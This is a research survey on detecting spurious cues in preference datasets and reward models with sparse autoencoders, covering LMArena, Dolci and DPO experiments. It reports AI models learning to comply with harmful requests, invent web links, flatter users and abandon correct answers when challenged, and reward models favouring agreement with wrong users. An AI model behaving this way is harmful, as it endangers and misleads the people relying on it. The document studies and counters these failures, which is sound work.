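Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already found signs of LMArena's problem with refusals in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on 14 preference datasets. The model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 after training on Chatbot Arena votes released in 2023, and to 58.1 with those from 2024. Training on HH-RLHF raised it to 93.1. The researchers suggested that the site's voters preferred toxic answers, but they tested each dataset as a whole and did not identify which votes lowered the score.

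*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe the skill that each Chatbot Arena prompt called for, embedded the descriptions, and split them into ever smaller groups with k-means. It then ranked 64 models by the votes within each group. In a group about inclusive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The group contained many toxic requests, on which voters favoured models that complied over models that refused.

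Embedding clustering therefore also found this cue, but only when a language model first turned each prompt into a short description. It took more work than the SAE, because the group's label contained nothing about refusals and someone had to notice that the ranking made no sense. The SAE directly produced a feature for refusals, with an estimate of its effect and a value for every pair.

Movva and colleagues' main comparison is with Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), a method that Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. It works almost entirely through a language model:

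1. The model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that would explain each vote, such as "select the more polite output".
2. K-means groups the principles by their embeddings, and one principle from each group goes forward.
3. The model applies each remaining principle to the data, deciding which response it favours or that it is not relevant.
4. The method keeps the principles that reproduce the most votes.

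Movva and colleagues compared the SAE with ICAI on five datasets. For each dataset, they entered each method's ten strongest features into a regression that controlled for length. Of the SAE's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. When they put both sets in the same regression, 34 SAE features and 21 ICAI principles were significant. ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where 8 of its principles and 4 SAE features remained significant in the joint regression.

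Part of the gap may come from finer measurement of the SAE features, because these regressions used graded values for them but a language model's verdicts for ICAI's principles. The content of the lists is more informative than the gap. None of ICAI's ten principles for LMArena mentioned Markdown or unsafe responses, and none for Community Alignment mentioned sustainability. ICAI's principles tended to be general, such as answering the question with specifics.

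ICAI can find formatting cues when it is allowed more principles. In their own study of biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles and picked out suspicious ones by hand. One, a preference for numbered lists, applied to 45.5 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs and agreed with the vote in 62.3 percent of those. That corresponds to a change in win rate of about 25 points before controlling for length. They also found that these voters tended to reject responses that put neutrality ahead of information. The later comparison limited ICAI to ten principles, which may have made it miss some specific findings.

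Another weakness of ICAI is that a principle's effect depends on the model and method used to apply it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same lists of principles using either a language-model judge or a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods agreed on only about 73 percent of pairs. Different language models also often disagreed about which response a given principle favoured.

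An SAE feature's value on a pair does not depend on how anyone reads its label, so its coefficient doesn't either. But the labels themselves can be read in different ways, and the comparison of preferences across datasets depended on how GPT-5-mini interpreted each description.

### Changing the votes on refusals

Because every pair had a value for the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues could pick out the LMArena pairs with the largest values. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25 percent.

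The reward model trained on the original votes had an accuracy of 8.9 percent on the safety questions, far below guessing, because it had learned to prefer the unsafe response. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised this to 46.2 percent and did not significantly change accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions.

Swapping the labels provides stronger evidence than the regressions because the researchers could observe the effect on a trained model. It shows that a small set of votes was responsible for much of the damage, but not that finding them required an SAE. Many refusals contain stock phrases such as "I can't assist with that", so a text search or a language model would probably have found many of the same pairs. Swapping also removed 1,000 harmful examples and added 1,000 examples of rewarded refusals. Deleting the pairs instead would have separated these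 two effects.

The same votes determine LMArena's ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. On this scale, a 112-point gain raises a model's chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 66 percent. Part of the movement comes from counting each refusal as a win, and leaving those pairs out would probably have changed the ranking less.

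## Predicting what a preference dataset will teach, then training on it

By swapping 1,000 votes, Movva and colleagues showed that a small set of preference pairs can change what a reward model learns. Bhalla and colleagues attempted the harder task of predicting what a chat model would learn from Dolci's preference data. They searched the preference pairs to make their prediction, trained the model on them with DPO, and compared the outcome with the prediction.

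*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the Olmo models, built the dataset of 259,922 pairs. About 125,000 pairs match a chosen response from a large Qwen3 model with a rejected one from a very small Qwen3 model. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

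Ai2 wanted the two responses in a pair to differ sharply. According to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), early versions of the dataset in which strong models wrote all the responses did not improve on older data, probably because the chosen and rejected responses had become too similar. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the chosen response is also at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one.

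Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on that model's activations. Their reader model was therefore the same model that they would later train with DPO. (The paper's main text says the SAE reads layer 24 and its appendix says layer 20. The two also disagree about part of the SAE's training data, which would make the work harder to repeat.)

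A large SAE often splits one behaviour across many narrow features, so the researchers grouped features into clusters before searching. One search started from kinds of response and the other from kinds of prompt.

### Starting from the responses

This search looks for parts of the dataset where the preferred responses show unusually much, or unusually little, of some concept:

1. The researchers group features that tend to fire on the same texts. They link the 1 percent of feature pairs with the highest mutual information, which measures how much one feature's activity reveals about the other's, and look for densely linked groups. This gives 814 feature clusters, including one about Judaism and Christianity.
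2. They group the preference pairs by content. For each pair, they add up how often each feature cluster fires in the chosen response and in the rejected one. K-means on these totals gives 512 data clusters with a median size of 401 pairs. They leave out the 5 percent of pairs with the least feature activity.
3. They score every pair on every feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1 percent of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the features in the cluster.
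4. For each combination of a data cluster and a feature cluster, they compute Δ, the mean score inside the data cluster minus the mean score outside it.
5. They check each Δ on two halves of the data and rank the combinations that pass.

Step 2 deliberately clusters the pairs without regard to which response won. Suppose two pairs each contain a violent story and a refusal to write one, and the refusal won in only one of them. Their totals are similar, so they end up in the same cluster, and the researchers can then test which side usually wins there. Clustering by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have separated the winning refusals from the losing ones in advance, and the researchers would only have rediscovered that split.

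For example, a feature cluster might contain 20 features related to web links. If 8 of them pass the threshold only in the chosen response of a pair and 2 only in the rejected one, the cluster's score for that pair is (8 − 2)/20 = 0.30. If the score averages 0.30 across a data cluster about sensitive topics and 0.05 across the rest of the dataset, then Δ = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

### What the outside comparison and the split-half check add

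Longer texts activate more features, and Dolci's chosen responses are often longer, so many feature clusters will have a positive average score even if nobody prefers the concepts they represent. In the example, the 0.05 outside the data cluster could come from length alone. Subtracting it leaves the part of the preference specific to sensitive topics.

The subtraction removes only the length effect that the data cluster shares with the rest of the dataset. If the chosen responses on sensitive topics are much longer than usual, some of the 0.25 may still come from length. The subtraction also cancels out any preference that is equally strong everywhere. If bold text scored 0.30 in every data cluster, its Δ would always be zero, even though the model would likely learn to use it.

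Goodfire's public viewer for Dolci helps with both problems. It marks each feature cluster as leaning towards chosen responses, rejected responses, both or neither, so a universal preference remains visible. Its default ranking subtracts from each Δ the data cluster's average over all feature clusters and the feature cluster's average over all data clusters. If the chosen responses on sensitive topics are so long that most feature clusters have a Δ near 0.20 there, little of the 0.25 for links will remain after the subtraction.

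The split-half check divides the pairs into even- and odd-numbered rows and computes Δ on each half. A combination is kept if both values have the same sign, and by default the paper's method ranks combinations by the smaller of the two. An effect that comes from a few extreme pairs in one half therefore ranks low.

The ranking matters more than the sign test, because there are about 417,000 possible combinations (512 × 814) and a meaningless one has an even chance of getting the same sign in both halves of the data. Requiring at least 10 features and 25 pairs removes some of the least reliable combinations. The sign test also cannot detect a confound that affects both halves, such as a difference in length or a batch of near-identical prompts spread over odd and even rows. The viewer's help text warns against reading its z-scores as significance levels, because they are too large.

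### Starting from the prompts

A preference for refusing can be good or bad depending on the prompt, so the second search fixes the kind of prompt first:

1. For each prompt, the researchers record which features fire. For each pair of responses, they subtract each feature's activity in the rejected response from its activity in the chosen one.
2. They cluster the features twice. Features that fire on similar prompts form prompt clusters. Features whose chosen-minus-rejected differences rise and fall together form response clusters.
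3. For each prompt cluster, they select the examples whose prompts express it most strongly.
4. They compute Δ as before, this time as the average chosen-minus-rejected score of the selected examples minus that of all the others. Before averaging, they rescale each feature so that one with large activations does not dominate.

A high Δ suggests a hypothesis such as "when the prompt is a physics question, the preferred response contains more praise". GPT-5-mini labels the clusters from examples, and a person then browses the pairs. The labels don't affect the statistics, but they do affect which findings are pursued. Bhalla and colleagues chose some of the "most interesting and egregious" findings, so their examples don't show how many high-ranking combinations were dull or wrong.

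### How well the predictions matched

The researchers sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO training. They ran the SAE on both sets and compared the change in each feature cluster with the change they had predicted from the preference data.

The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9) for the search that starts from responses, and 58 percent (R² = 0.58) for the search that starts from prompts. The researchers expected the second figure to be lower because a prompt cluster often covers only about 0.1 percent of the data, or some 260 pairs, and so has little influence on training.

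Goodfire cites the 0.9 in its post as evidence that it can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen, but the test supports a narrower claim. The prompts came from Dolci itself, so the test does not show how the model behaves on prompts that other users write. The researchers also used the same features to make the prediction and to measure the outcome. If a feature labelled "praise" really responds to exclamation marks, the prediction can succeed without any change in praise. Both the prediction and the measurement also miss any behaviour that no feature represents.

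Some agreement is also unsurprising, since DPO trains the model to prefer the chosen responses. Length could account for part of the fit, because a model that learns to write longer answers will activate many features more often. Measuring what the SAE contributes would require comparing it with a simpler predictor, such as the difference in word count between chosen and rejected responses. Bhalla and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

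The search with an R² of 0.9 mainly found widespread habits such as formatting, stock refusals and an assistant-like tone, while most of the surprising behaviours came from the search with an R² of 0.58. For these behaviours, separate tests of the trained model are better evidence than the overall correlation.

### What the model learned

The table shows those tests for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the last four used 100 prompts written for the purpose.

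| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Average rate of harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| Inventing links on sensitive topics | Number of links that did not work | 37 | 412 |
| Flattering people who ask about physics | Praise, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 |
| Writing an odd genre of fan fiction | Average of seven genre markers, from 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 |
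| Recognizing benchmarks | Share named correctly | 8% | 25% |

The search from responses found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected one refused. Many of the requests used fiction as a pretext. One asked the model to play a rogue AI in a lawless fictional world and find a drug dealer. Before DPO, the model refused to help with a supposed thriller scene about illegally converting a handgun to fire automatically. After DPO, it tried to help.

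The rate of harmful responses rose in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues trained, including Olmo 3 7B. An independent group also found that DPO made Olmo 3 less safe. The benchmarks cover many kinds of harmful request, so the increase is not limited to fiction. The Llama model also answered more harmless requests (98.8 percent, up from 88.8), which suggests that it had become less inclined to refuse requests of any kind.

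In its account of the work, Ai2 (2026) accepts the finding about its own data, though it says Goodfire traced "part of" the regression to such pairs. Ai2 describes Goodfire's experiments and does not report replicating them.

**Invented links.** Some prompts asked for resources on topics such as the stigma of unemployment. In the paper's examples, the chosen responses included web addresses, while the rejected ones named organizations without linking to them. After DPO, the model produced many more links, and the researchers checked them by hand and found that almost all were invented. The table's count of invented links comes from a program that requested each address, so it may include a few real pages that block automated requests.

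Links are a clear spurious cue. They make an answer look well sourced whether or not they work, and a judge that cannot open them can reward only the appearance of good sourcing.

In one pair, a user asked about two thought experiments based on the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two openings. The chosen response called the questions great and told the user that their confusion was a sign of deep thinking. The rejected response started with the physics. The test prompts were stranger, with nonsense equations and fake mathematical notation. The trained model flattered the people who wrote them more than before, but the average score was still low, at 2.18 out of 7.

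**Fan fiction.** One cluster consisted of requests for stories in which a character relaxes in a pond and passes gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses described the scene in detail and the rejected ones were polite refusals, so the preference data favored answering over refusing, as it did with the harmful requests. Goodfire describes the model as enthusiastic about such requests after DPO. But the model already scored 3.26 before DPO, and the researchers found a substantially larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data, so DPO strengthened an existing habit.

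Some prompts described several research datasets and asked which one suited a project. In one pair, the chosen response recommended COCO, a large collection of labelled images, and explained why, while the rejected response was just "coco". After DPO, the model more often named a benchmark correctly from a description that omitted its name. Developers may not want this, because test results can be misleading when the model recognizes the test.

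Both responses in the pair name the right dataset but differ in their explanations, so the pair does not obviously teach the model to identify datasets. The test counted an answer as correct if it contained the benchmark's name. A model that had only learned to write longer answers and mention more candidates could therefore also have scored higher.

DPO also increased the use of bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers could count these with a plain text search, so this result does not depend on a language-model judge or the SAE.

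### Habits that no single pair shows

Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic in general. But the average score on 15 sycophancy tests barely changed, and a search of Dolci found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics cluster. Goodfire concluded that the increase in sycophancy was limited to unusual contexts.

Blank and colleagues found a large increase with a different test. They asked a model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with a remark such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer in 12 percent of cases before DPO and 32 percent afterwards. Training on Dolci also more than doubled the rate for a version of Tülu 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bhalla and colleagues used, so the choice of test probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of model. Bhalla and colleagues included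 a similar "are you sure" task, but averaged its results with those of 14 other tasks that measure things like flattery and agreement on political questions.

The pairs contain no obvious source for this habit. Only 4 percent are multi-turn conversations, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those, the correction is usually legitimate and both responses accept it. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time. Someone reading these pairs would expect training to make the model less sycophantic.

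The cause appears to be the models that wrote the responses. The large Qwen3 model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo only on pairs from these two models, it gave in 35 percent of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

DPO's implicit reward offers an explanation. If model C wrote every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

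ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to response y. This reward is high for anything that C is more likely to write than R, including responses that appear nowhere in the data. Blank and colleagues replaced the probabilities with the two models' rates of giving in and trained 15 models on pairs from different writers. The logarithm of the ratio predicted how often the trained model gave in, with an R² of 0.76. That prediction requires testing the two writers and does not require reading a single pair.

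They also tried to find the pairs responsible for the sycophancy, using the method from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). It averages the activations over a model's response after DPO and subtracts the average over its response before DPO to get a direction for the change in behaviour. It then ranks training pairs by how closely the difference between their chosen and rejected responses matches that direction. Removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce the sycophancy. A random sample of 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

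Brand preferences may be another case. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that DPO changed which brands models recommend. A search of Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs found those brands in only three chosen responses and one rejected response. For Tülu 3, whose preference data GPT-4o had judged, DPO moved the model's recommendations towards GPT-4o's favourites by 8 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 14. Indirect associations elsewhere in the data could be responsible, according to the paper.

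Neither study searched the pairs with SAE features. A faint tendency might show up in a feature's average over 125,000 pairs even if no reader could see it in a single pair. But Bhalla and colleagues' ranking favours combinations that stand out from the rest of the dataset, so it would not favour a signal that is the same everywhere.

### Attempts to stop the model from learning them

The researchers tried to block these behaviours with the methods they had tested on planted traits such as the goblins. For harmful requests, they measured each response with a refusal direction rather than the SAE. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

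Reward shaping worked best. It adds a term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(βΔ_θ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here Δ_θ is how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses. How strongly a pair changes the model is proportional to 1 − σ(·), with the same expression inside the brackets. Δ_θ is zero at the start of training, so under ordinary DPO this factor is 0.5 for every pair.

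Suppose λ is −2, the chosen response complies (s⁺ = −1) and the rejected one refuses (s⁻ = 1). The added term is −2 × (−2) = 4, and the strength falls to about 0.02, so the model hardly learns from the pair. If the refusal is chosen instead, the term is −4 and the strength rises to about 0.98. Reward shaping can therefore reduce learning from pairs that favor an unwanted behavior and increase learning from pairs that favor the opposite.

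The table shows the average rate of harmful responses. The 70B version of Tülu 3 used its own preference data, and the other models used Dolci.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO without 5% of the pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

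With reward shaping, general accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO's, but refusals of harmless requests increased. Llama answered 84.4 percent of these requests, fewer than before DPO, and two of the other three models also answered fewer.

The filtering results are more informative about the data. The researchers removed the 5 percent of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly compared with the chosen one. For Llama, this brought the rate of harmful responses back to its level before DPO. This is good evidence that those pairs caused the increase, although the researchers selected them using the refusal direction rather than the SAE clusters.

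Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one formatting style at a time and compared several ways of detecting it. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall. With most detectors, suppressing one style also reduced others. For instance, a linear classifier trained to detect bold text behaved more like a detector of formatting in general.

SAE features had narrower effects, probably because an SAE splits "style" into separate features, such as bold text and tables. They also reduced formatting less, possibly because the researchers used only one feature per style, from an existing SAE. A feature for bold text in Markdown, for example, may not respond to bold text in LaTeX.

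The remedies had much less effect on the four behaviours tied to particular prompts, and only the change in invented links was statistically reliable. A plain text filter that removed the 9,732 pairs with a web address in the chosen response reduced the number of invented links from 412 to 354, still far above the 37 before DPO. Reward shaping left the number between 399 and 429.

The strongest reward shaping lowered the praise score on physics questions from 2.18 to 1.80. Reward shaping also lowered the benchmark recognition rate from 25 to 23 percent. Deleting the whole prompt cluster didn't help in either case where the researchers tried it. Benchmark recognition rose slightly, to 28 percent, and the fan-fiction score rose from 3.87 to 3.91.

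Those two results count against Goodfire's statement that its approach identifies the clusters of examples responsible for a behaviour. If a cluster were the main cause, training without it should have weakened the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the behaviours are entangled with others learned from the remaining data. For fan fiction, they point to the stories in the SFT data, whose influence DPO may amplify whenever it rewards creative writing or compliance. If so, the search correctly identified a behaviour that would grow, but not the pairs one would have to remove to prevent it.

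### The argument against clustering embeddings

Goodfire argues in its post that embedding clustering "bundles all aspects of your data into a single vector", while features separate the different things a model could learn. It also argues that a language model asked to read the dataset "has to guess what will be learned", whereas features let researchers measure this directly.

The first argument fits earlier experiments, in which ordinary embeddings grouped texts by topic and hid differences in style. But Goodfire's own search also runs k-means on one vector per preference pair. Each entry in the vector represents a feature cluster with a readable label, and the resulting data clusters are largely topical too. The researchers then compare chosen and rejected responses within each data cluster. This is the useful step, and an analyst could do the same with clusters from embeddings.

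Neither the post nor the paper reports an embedding-clustering baseline on Dolci. A fair one would cluster the prompts and compare the chosen and rejected responses in each cluster for length, links, refusals, praise and formatting. It would probably find the pond stories, which share a distinctive subject, and the benchmark questions, which share a template. It might also find the links on sensitive topics, since a program can count web addresses. Praise for physics questions would be harder to find, because someone would first have to think of measuring praise.

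Xiao and Aranguri's work gives a further reason to want that baseline, because it found three of the same kinds of cue without an SAE, using vectors whose dimensions have no names. They clustered training pairs from Olmo 2, an earlier model, by differences in activations. They compared 350 pairs with the model's changed responses to 350 user prompts, and found clusters for bold titles, for long replies to short greetings, and for pairs that rewarded harmful compliance. Some of the harmful compliance appeared only when a request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Removing 30,000 of the 378,341 pairs and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78 percent. The method needs a model that has already gone through DPO, so it cannot warn a developer in advance. Aranguri works at Goodfire and is also an author of the Dolci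 paper.

Features measure which concepts the reader model represents in a text, but whether training will change that model's behaviour accordingly is still a prediction. Goodfire did not compare its predictions with a language model's, or test whether the features have to come from the model being trained. The loss of safeguards that its Llama features pointed to also appeared in the Olmo models, so features from another model may sometimes work too.

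Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it is building the method into Silico, a platform for designing models, and it invites readers of the post to sign up for access. Outsiders can at least examine the clusters in the public viewer. Dolci and the Olmo training recipes are also open, so anyone with enough computing power can run the missing baselines.

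## Cues found inside reward models

Preference votes can show that responses with a certain property win more often, but not that a reward model trained on those votes uses the property. Researchers can test this directly by changing one feature inside the model while keeping the text fixed, or by editing the text while keeping the model fixed, and measuring how much the score changes. Both tests confirm a suspected cue. Discovering one is a separate task, and in several of the studies below, the researchers had chosen the cue before they looked at any features.

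### Removing a feature and scoring the answer again

In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs on six layers of a preference model (another name for a reward model). The model had about 7 billion parameters, was based on the older language model GPT-J, and had been trained on HH-RLHF. Each SAE had about 32,000 features.

They started with the 2,000 pairs that had the largest gap between the chosen and rejected scores. Removing every feature individually would have taken too long, so they first estimated each feature's effect from gradients, much as OpenAI later did with attribution. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects one at a time, rerunning the model each time. For example, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score did not change because the feature was not active there.

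To check what sparse autoencoder features in reward models represented, researchers wrote short conversations, edited the answers, and removed the matching features to see whether the effect of the edit disappeared.

| Cue | Effect of the edit on the score | Effect of removing the features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower than for an irrelevant fact or a joke | Explained part of the gap |
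| Repeating earlier text | Lower, mainly for exact repeats | Narrowed the gap |
| Web addresses | Lower than for an unrelated fact about Paris | Did not close the gap, even with five features removed |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | Cancelled the gain for one wording of the answer but not for another |
| Telling users they are right | Higher, even when they are wrong | Cancelled part of the gain |

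The text edits provide good evidence that the model responded to these cues. The evidence that particular features were responsible for this response is weaker, because removing the features rarely cancelled the whole effect. Other features may have caused the rest, or the edit may have changed something else. For instance, an answer with a full stop scored better than one without, so an edit that added or removed a full stop could change the score by itself. Riggs argued that features help detect such changes, because they show what else an edit has added or removed.

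Features for film titles and famous people's names seemed to affect the reward model's score, but Riggs could not get the expected result by editing text. Riggs later suspected that they belonged to a broader group of features that respond to items in a list.

Riggs also doubted that the method, as they had built it, could find spurious features across a large dataset without supervision. It had missed some of the features that affected the score, and they had examined only 2,000 of about 155,000 pairs.

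The work included no simpler baseline. In discussion of it, one reader pointed out that developers already read high-scoring answers, guess at a cue and test it by editing the text. Another counted strings in HH-RLHF and thought the counts for "https://" and "I don't know" easily showed why the reward model had learned to score them low. A string count might have been enough to find those two cues.

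Some of the edits were also unlike anything in the training data. As far as Riggs knew, the assistant in HH-RLHF never thanks itself and then answers its own thanks. The model may therefore have scored "Thank you. No problem!" highly because it handles unfamiliar text badly, and it may not rely on thanks when it scores ordinary answers.

### Features for safe and unsafe answers

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched a reward model for features related to safety. They trained reward models from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, and then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each reward model's activations. They ranked the features by

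s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ is a feature's total activity over all chosen responses, h⁻ is its total over the rejected ones, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. C keeps rare features from ranking high by chance. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only about 0.02.

GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5. They did this to remove patterns that separate chosen from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. Those patterns are the most likely spurious cues, so the researchers discarded the features that would have been most useful for finding them.

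To confirm that the 32 features mattered, the researchers used them to score every preference pair. They then swapped the labels of the pairs that most favoured safety and trained a new reward model. The table shows the 1B model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark after swapping the labels of 5 percent of the pairs, for four ways of choosing the pairs.

| Pairs chosen by | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
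| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Chance | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Gap between the two rewards | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features identified pairs that affected the model's safety and little else. Swapping 0.5 percent of the pairs, about 500, lowered the safety score to 83.1. As with Movva and colleagues' swapped refusals, retraining on the changed data shows how those pairs affect the model. The language-model baseline did badly, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Shi and colleagues did not test a classifier on text embeddings or a search for stock refusals, either of which would have been a harder baseline to beat.

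They also deleted the 4 percent of pairs that least favoured safety, which raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model. These gains are small, given that deleting random pairs moved the 1B score by up to about a point.

This kind of cleaning risks removing useful pairs, as two low-scoring examples show. In one, the chosen response explained how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, and the rejected response advised against it. That label looks like a mistake. In the other, the chosen response explained how to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated GIF for personal use, and the rejected response refused. The second pair had the lower score, so the method would delete it first, even though that pair could teach a model not to refuse a fairly harmless request.

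In a small direct test, the researchers multiplied one safety feature's activity by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The average score of the chosen responses rose by 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs.

### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the lower half of a Llama 3 model, passes the activations for the last token through an SAE encoder, and computes the score as a weighted sum:

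r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i, and wᵢ is a weight the model learns from preference data. If only two features are active, at 2 and 5, and their weights are 0.3 and −0.1, the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, so a developer can see how much each feature raised or lowered the score. *IR³* (2026) breaks down a reconstructed reward function in a similar way to look for the features behind high scores on bad behaviour.

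The SARM paper presents mostly features that a developer would want. Features for calculations, programming and ethical considerations have positive weights, while those for offensive language and harmful advice have negative weights. The paper reports no spurious cue, but its example texts suggest a candidate. The "ethical considerations" feature also fires on an invitation to ask further questions, and a feature for guidance and support fires on "Take care!" The model may therefore reward a friendly closing line regardless of what comes before it. Adding such a line to poor answers would test this, but the paper does not report that experiment.

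Researchers increased the weight of one safety feature in a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. A larger weight must change the score wherever the feature is active and nowhere else, so the result confirms that the feature fires mainly on those preferred responses. It doesn't confirm that the feature's label correctly explains why it fires on them.

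The researchers compared SARM with baselines on accuracy, not on how well it finds cues. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 68.4 when they replaced the trained SAE encoder with a random layer of the same size. They did not compare its features with embeddings or with a simple analysis of the preference data.

A good benchmark score also doesn't rule out reliance on spurious cues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for simple readable properties, such as length thresholds and counts of list items, without using an SAE. In the benchmark's Focus section, rejected responses differed mainly in length and formatting. SARM's highest score, 96.0, was on Focus, where a reward model could do well partly by penalizing long, heavily formatted answers.

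### Style in preference training

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied a language model during preference training, not a reward model. They froze Gemma 2 and an existing SAE, and trained a small adapter between them. For each token, the adapter decides which features to strengthen or weaken:

x′ = x + W_dec v

x is the model's activation vector, v lists the adapter's changes to the features, and W_dec is the SAE's decoder. Everything the adapter learns has to pass through features that have labels, so the researchers can inspect what the preference data encourages.

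The researchers trained the adapter on a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, that a reward model had annotated. They used SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. A language model then used the features' labels to sort them into "alignment" features, such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features, such as Markdown, lists and punctuation. The researchers cancelled the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

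| Model | All changes kept | Alignment changes cancelled | Style changes cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Both adapters relied more on style features than on alignment features. Ferrao and colleagues divided each increase in loss by the number of features in the group. The increase per feature was about 37 times as large for style as for alignment in the 2B model, and nearly 6 times as large in the 9B model.

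That comparison counts every feature in a group, including those the adapter rarely changes. The paper's figures on active features suggest that the 9B adapter changed about 24 style features and 5 alignment features on a typical token. If so, an active style feature mattered about as much, on average, as an active alignment feature in the 9B model. In the 2B model, an active style feature still mattered about 13 times as much.

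Retraining gave another reason for caution about the larger model, which had used style features but could largely do without them. When the researchers barred the adapter from using these features, the 9B version reached a loss of 2.62, close to the original 2.46. The 2B version did worse, with a loss of 3.90. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 for the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 for the 9B model.

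The adapters also badly damaged the models. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its score on school math problems fell from 75.7 to zero. Ordinary preference training does not usually cause such large drops, so it may rely less on style.

The researchers chose the two categories in advance, but not the individual features. One of the ten features that the 2B adapter strengthened most was for dashes and em dashes, which also became more common after DPO on Dolci. This is closer to discovering a cue than most results from reward models. Counting punctuation in UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses might have revealed the same pattern, but the paper reports no such count and no embedding baseline for finding cues. It does compare the adapter with full fine-tuning on preference loss and general benchmarks, and with fixed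 steering vectors on preference loss.

### Suppressing a known cue

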